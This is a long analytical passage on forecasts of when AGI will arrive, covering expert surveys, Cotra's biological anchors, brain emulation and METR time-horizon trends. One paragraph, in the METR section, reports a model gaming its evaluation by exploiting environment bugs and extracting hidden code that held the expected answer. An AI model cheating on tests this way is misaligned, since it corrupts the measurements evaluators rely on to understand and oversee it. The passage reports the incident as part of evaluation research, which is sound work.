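| Published AI researchers | 2016 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | Same | 2164 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Same | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2020 | A system passes a four-part test that includes robotics | About 2070 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Same | 2033 |
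| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |

An earlier LEAP survey shows how easily a panel's answers can be misreported. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the "rapid" one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 20 percent for the rapid scenario if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that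 the main findings stood, according to a summary of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

### The heads of AI companies

The people who run AI companies give earlier dates for AGI than almost any panel. According to 80,000 Hours, they expect it in two to five years, while Sarma and colleagues put the range at one to four. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2026 to 2027 for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the LEAP panel's forecasts "fall far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

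Company leaders have a financial stake in their forecasts, because their ability to raise money depends on what investors expect. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that they make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". But they see new systems months before outsiders do, so their forecasts draw on some information that others lack.

Their employees have made similar statements. In July 2026, 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the companies will soon have AI that surpasses the most able humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to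 develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Marketing is a weaker explanation for this request, because it could slow down the signatories' own employers. It is still possible, since warning that a product will soon be powerful also advertises it.

The leaders' record depends on how strictly their forecasts are graded. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades prominent predictions as hits or misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by the same date. A forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

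The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders' forecasts had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That correction might work for products already under development. Nobody has tested it on a forecast of AGI, and tripling the predicted wait is no help if the forecaster has misjudged what AGI requires.

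### How the question changes the answer

The largest known effect of wording is the gap between forecasts for "all tasks" and forecasts for "all jobs", which has exceeded 60 years in all three AI Impacts surveys. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines surpassed them at every task. But both questions included an instruction to ignore anything at which being human is an advantage in itself, so anyone who reasoned this way disregarded it.

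The order of the questions may also have caused the gap. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date than someone who has been asked about "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later date may come from more careful thought, and the popular 2047 figure may be too early for the event it describes. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

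They also asked the question in two forms. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Only the first of these dates falls within the 2030 to 2050 window. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two sets of answers.

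AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the result also depends heavily on whether analysts combine the respondents' curves by taking their median or their average. Its author had very little confidence that the median was the better choice.

### Who answers

Only 15 percent of invited researchers took the AI Impacts survey in 2023, and 17 percent in 2022. These rates are fairly normal for a large survey of specialists, but they could bias the results if people with strong views about AGI are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance. They found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates and that only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample.

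The same 7.6 percent is also a weakness, because most respondents were experts on some part of AI who had given little thought to the question. The smaller polls have the opposite problem, since their participants had thought about AGI at length, but mostly because they already took it seriously. No sample avoids both problems, and a larger one wouldn't help. The 2023 survey had a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one because more people took part, but individual researchers still disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

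### What a moving median implies

A good forecaster's median should change when new evidence arrives, but not in a direction anyone can predict. If panel members expect to give an earlier date next year, they already have a reason to give an earlier date now. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that the forecasters have been slow to respond to evidence, and that their current date is wrong in the same direction as the previous ones.

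Forecasts have moved earlier less consistently than people often suggest. Between 2016 and 2023, surveyed researchers moved their date for HLMI earlier, but they first pushed their date for the automation of all jobs back by 28 years and then brought it forward by 48. By 2023, they gave later dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey. The Metaculus median fell by several decades and then rose by two years. Survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and people who build models all saw ChatGPT at about the same time and read one another's work, so their methods are not very independent. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods.

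Expert medians also tend to stay about 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of AI cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. The median in their own survey was 27 years away. The 2023 AI Impacts median was 24 years away, and so was the LEAP experts' median in 2026. The surveys use different definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But 25 years is also a comfortable answer for someone who believes AGI is possible and sees no clear route to it.

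Shorter forecasts provide a better test because some can already be checked. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd's own LEAP forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was higher than most, at 32 percent by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September.

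Mathematics also provides a rare check on a long-range forecast. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Respondents to the 2023 survey were wrong about which abilities would be hard, as well as about the speed of progress. They had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems.

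Progress on tests doesn't settle how close AI is to replacing workers, so it doesn't establish that AGI will also arrive decades before the surveys' dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted progress in 2025 about equally well. Lifland and Erdil, for example, can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by many years about AGI, because they differ on how much remains to be done after AI passes the tests. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, as Todd acknowledges.

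The surveys' dates for HLMI are therefore more likely to be too late than too early, but the past errors don't show by how much. The 2023 median can't sensibly be moved 13 years earlier for every year since then, because that would put HLMI in the past. A correction of about ten years would put the 2047 and 2050 medians near the middle of the window and move a good deal of probability to dates before 2030. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who thought that superintelligence itself might arrive in 2027.

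## Estimates based on the human brain

The human brain is a physical system that produces general intelligence with a limited amount of computing. A computer with as much computing power, running the right software, should be able to match it. Researchers who accept this can estimate when AGI will arrive without relying on surveys. They estimate how much computing the brain does, or how much it took to produce the brain, and then work out when a company could afford that much.

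Moravec and Kurzweil looked at the computing power needed to run a mind, measured as the operations per second of a working brain. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, collected several such estimates, which varied widely. One of Moravec's methods implied that computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour. Other estimates put the key date around 2019, or between 2042 and 2087. Muehlhauser gave the approach very little weight, partly because most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software was the harder problem. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survives outdoors and finds its own energy.

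Companies train AI models instead of writing them by hand, so the difficulty of producing the software can be partly measured by how much computation training takes. Training usually takes far more computation than running the finished model. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many.

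### The brain's operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts, including Sandberg, and compared four methods. He most trusted the one that counts what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to imitate each signal, imitating the whole brain takes roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

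Another method starts with the computing power machines need to do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He only briefly mentions a method based on how much information the brain's parts send one another.

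Physics suggests an upper limit on how fast the brain can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that.

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Computers had reached 10<sup>15</sup> well before he wrote. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second in 2020, and ten $10,000 chips would together have supplied 10<sup>15</sup>. But a computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.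 Carlsmith also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020) used his figure to estimate what it would cost to train "transformative AI" (TAI) and when somebody could afford it. TAI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything people can do remotely, which is close to AGI.

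Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows which biological quantity is the right comparison, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32, with an adjustment | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
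| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting months or years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
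| Evolution | It takes as much computing as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | It takes more than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra set it around 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she assumed that human designs are less efficient. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to determine whether a change to the model helped. This feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text, but may take months when it learns to run a long project. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters, the values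 that training adjusts. Cotra expected a brain-sized model to have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.

In the medium-horizon case, for example, the middle value for H is about 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), and N is about 10<sup>14</sup>. Multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> by 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> and by 10<sup>14</sup> gives 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and that range alone changes the estimate by about eight orders of magnitude.

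For evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, which adds up to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over the 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* later lowered the figure to at most 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>.

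The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon do the same. She calculated that if they could, training a model to learn new video games about as quickly as people do would cost only around $2 million, yet nobody had trained such a model.

### A lifetime of computing

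The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years. If machines learned as efficiently as people, a training run of that size could produce AGI.

AI companies passed this figure years ago. Training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023, or twenty lifetimes' worth, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close to that. The highest estimate so far, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 940 lifetimes' worth, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

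None of these models is AGI, so 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was not enough with the training methods that companies have had. The simple version of the argument fails even if the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. A lifetime at that rate comes to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used nine times as much. GPT-6 Astra would fall short of a lifetime's computation only if the brain performed more than about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, ten times the top of that range.

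Cotra had expected the simple version to fail, and multiplied the anchor by about a thousand. One reason was that machines need much more experience than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Another reason was that babies may be born with some sense of faces, language and how objects move. A third was that human technology tends to cost far more to manufacture than its natural counterparts, by three to five orders of magnitude in one brief comparison that Cotra used.

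This brought her median to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. She then raised it to 10<sup>28</sup>, because companies could already afford runs in the lower part of the range and would have been making enormous profits if those runs were enough. GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and has probably passed the equivalent of 10<sup>28</sup>, because Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020 and a FLOP now achieves far more. But she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight, so its failure changes her overall forecast very little.

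The same total compute can also reflect very different kinds of learning. GPT-3's training took roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a human brain performs in a lifetime, even though the model went through a hundred lifetimes of text. It therefore used about a thousandth as much computing on each second of material as a brain does. The strongest models also don't need the largest training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stated that most of its Claude models from 2026 used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in many cases considerably less.

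### From computing to a date

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training. She expected better algorithms to halve the necessary computing every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy.

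According to Epoch AI's summary, these assumptions together gave a chance of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. About 39 percent of the probability fell between 2030 and 2050, slightly more than in the expert surveys.

Cotra badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal that nobody has reached. Algorithms for leading models have instead improved about threefold a year, which halves the computing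 needed in under eight months.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error in Cotra's date to this number. She predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well, but she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year in total, and it has grown 10.7-fold a year. Getting from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extension of Cotra's model that included AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. With the measured growth rates, the extended model gives 2030.

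A rough update of Cotra's original anchors gives a similar answer. Algorithms improved threefold a year over six years, so a FLOP now achieves about 700 times as much as in 2020, and GPT-6 Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with the old algorithms. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest run would reach the short-horizon median around the end of 2027, the medium-horizon median in early 2031 and the long-horizon median in about 2034, though growth that fast may not last until then.

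This sensitivity to one input is a reason to distrust both the new date and the old one. Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra's model was too confident because she had used fixed values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

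In 2022 Cotra also moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. She had come to think that an AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative, because it would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such an AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short training horizons more plausible. More recently she has given a 50 percent chance of a weaker milestone by 2031 or 2032. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year at 10 percent. By this she meant that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than a quarter.

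### Whole brain emulation

Another route to AGI is whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain by scanning it in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. This would require understanding how the parts of a brain work and connect, but not understanding intelligence in general.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) distinguishes eleven levels of detail at which the brain could be simulated, from abstract descriptions of what its regions do down to the quantum behaviour of its molecules. The paper grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, whose participants mostly expected the right level to lie somewhere in the middle. Simulating the brain as a network of neurons that send one another pulses takes about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Adding the electrical behaviour inside each neuron raises this to about 10<sup>22</sup>, and adding the cell's chemistry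 raises it to about 10<sup>25</sup>.

These figures are well above Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, while an AI only has to do the same tasks. Muehlhauser cites an AI Impacts calculation of when such a simulation could compete on cost with a person earning $100 an hour. It gave 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on the assumptions. These dates span the whole 2030 to 2050 window, but they are estimates for the hardware alone. A single rack of the chips Nvidia plans for 2027 should already perform more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

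Scanning is much further behind. The roadmap suggested recording the brain in blocks of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. A human brain contains about 10<sup>21</sup> such blocks, and at one byte each they would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

In 2014 Sandberg estimated when emulation might arrive using a Monte Carlo model, which runs a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges to produce a spread of dates. He varied inputs such as the level of detail required and the growth of computing power, and combined these with progress in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation needs sufficient computing power, scanning and neuroscience, so the slowest of these to develop sets the date. The middle of his results fell around 2060, after the 2030–2050 window, with decades of uncertainty on either side.

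Brain mapping has made progress since then, on a small scale. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of a complete adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger. In 2025 another consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and also recorded the activity of many of its neurons.

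An emulation needs more than a wiring map, which doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. In 1986, researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but nearly four decades later no simulation reproduced everything the worm does. Emulation is therefore unlikely to produce the first AGI unless AI dramatically speeds up neuroscience. It remains a fallback if progress with trained models stops.

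### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's computing needs are a fact about one design, produced by evolution. A machine with another design might need vastly more or less computing, so the biological figure doesn't show when somebody will build one. He expected the decisive advances to be new ideas that no trend in efficiency could capture. Nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many companies could by 1920, mainly because engineers knew more.

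The comparison Yudkowsky did suggest was very loose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he placed the right anchor for training between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from experience. By Cotra's figures, the two are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to move AI from the inefficient end of this range towards the efficient end, and therefore expected AGI well before 2050.

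Cotra's own report contains evidence that machines and biology can differ this much. Training AlphaStar took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as much as all animal brains performed in less than a second of evolution. AlphaStar beat nearly all human players of a complicated game, but if machines were only as efficient as evolution, it should have been no cleverer than the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

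Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors can still limit the plausible dates, though he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In his view, the anchors describe an unusually wasteful way to build AGI, by training one huge model with known methods. If that would work by 2060, AGI will probably arrive by then, since a better idea could only bring it forward. The argument assumes that the wasteful method would work at all. More computing doesn't supply missing training data, for example, and Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that even evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would be too little.

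Events since 2020 have partly supported both sides. The computing needed for a given ability has fallen several hundredfold in six years, so it depends heavily on the design, as Yudkowsky argued. But it has fallen at a fairly steady and measurable rate, as Cotra assumed and Yudkowsky doubted. Astral Codex Ten finds no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted, but credits him with one good argument against a median in the 2050s, which is that either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would use the intervening decades to find something better.

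### A case for less than 1 percent by 2043

Estimates based on the brain can also support a very late date for AGI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, a contest entry for Open Philanthropy, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had studied the physics of chips. They estimated that hardware would have to become about 100,000 times more cost-efficient to match the brain, but would improve at most 100-fold within 15 years.

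They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it had happened:

| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
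| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't delay it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product of these ten probabilities is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any list of ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low product. They defended theirs by arguing that the steps are general enough to cover most routes to AGI, and that they had raised some of the probabilities to allow for success in the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that countries would build chip factories much faster once AGI was on its way.

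The estimate for the brain matters less to the result than it might seem. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would rise only to 2.5 percent. If there were also certain to be enough chips and electricity, it would be a little over 5 percent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the requirement for cheap robots, the five ways progress might be derailed, and the two steps about algorithms and learning.

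The arrival claim requires much less than this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were estimating when AGI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost and on a large scale. They excluded AGI that is superhuman but expensive. They gave a 60 percent chance that researchers would have the necessary algorithms by 2043, and a 24 percent chance that AGIs would by then also learn faster than people. Someone could therefore accept all ten of their numbers and still think it fairly likely that an expensive AGI will exist before 2050.

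## Extrapolating computing power and AI performance

Forecasters can measure how fast AI has been improving and assume the trend continues, which requires no biological target. They have better data for this than Cotra had in 2020 because METR and Epoch AI now publish regularly updated measures of what the best models can do.

### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026). The computing power behind the largest models grows a little more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of about three.

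Effective compute rose about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. At twelvefold growth a year, a second increase of that size would take about five years, until around 2028. Forecasters care about this because performance on many tests has improved fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. These "scaling laws" are regularities in past data and could stop holding.

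The largest training runs have already fallen behind the fourfold trend. GPT-6 Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4 and took about 47 times as much computing to train, so training compute grew only threefold a year. 80,000 Hours thinks companies slowed down because they had found a better use for their money in reinforcement learning. Nearly all the computing had gone to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. From 2024 companies added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny fraction of training compute, so for two years it could grow much faster than the total. It now takes up more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total from now on.

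### METR's time horizons

Besides data on compute, a forecast of AGI needs a measure of what models can do with it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI ability in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 percent and 80 percent are the agent's 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer.

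A time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, since agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The long tasks METR has in mind resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

At a 50 percent success rate, GPT-2 could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take them a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. At an 80 percent success rate, they could do tasks of about three hours. The length of tasks that models can do doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate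 of the doubling time as 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

Cheating has made the newest models hard to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

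### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 37 according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in spring 2026. A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, much like grading pupils who have sat different exams. Epoch can therefore add harder tests without having to run every old model on them. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130.

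In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, five points above the previous best, and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. The index alone cannot show when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI would get. It is more useful for checking METR's results. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, pointed out that progress on the index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The speed-up METR found is therefore probably not just a result of testing models on coding, which the companies work on hardest.

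On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos Preview model, announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months. From that score, Todd estimated that Mythos would have an 80 percent horizon of about six hours. METR measured 3.1 hours, about half his estimate but about three times the one-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos.

### From three hours to a year of work

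The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 56 times as long as three hours, so it is 5.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.4 doublings away. Counting from September 2026, the dates at 80 percent success are:

| Doubling time | 167-hour task | 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
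| Seven months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

METR's confidence interval for the recent doubling time implies that models would reach the 2,000-hour task between spring 2029 and autumn 2030. The date depends more on whether the recent trend or the older one is used, and forecasters disagree about which to use. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had no room left to expand. That hadn't happened by November. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up in progress at Anthropic, for which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons began to double every two months, models would reach the 2,000-hour task in spring 2028.

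Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shorten. They argue that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over a month has most of the skills it needs to do so over a year. A commenter on Todd's article came to doubt this, because junior programmers who become good at tasks of several weeks are still far from able to lead a project that lasts years.

### What the sum depends on

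Errors in the horizons themselves have little effect on the projected dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error that large would shift the dates in the table by five to eight months.

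The starting point is also a little out of date. The three-hour figure matches METR's May figure for Mythos, and Metavert noted in October that METR's list still had no 80 percent figures for newer leading models. Counting from May would make all four dates four months earlier.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, and that claims about exponential progress therefore have no firm meaning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a concrete example in METR's data. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.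 The best models were moving through this easier range around 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up may have come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. That supports an extrapolation that starts at three hours, but only up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the collection. Nobody has tested whether the pattern continues to 2,000 hours.

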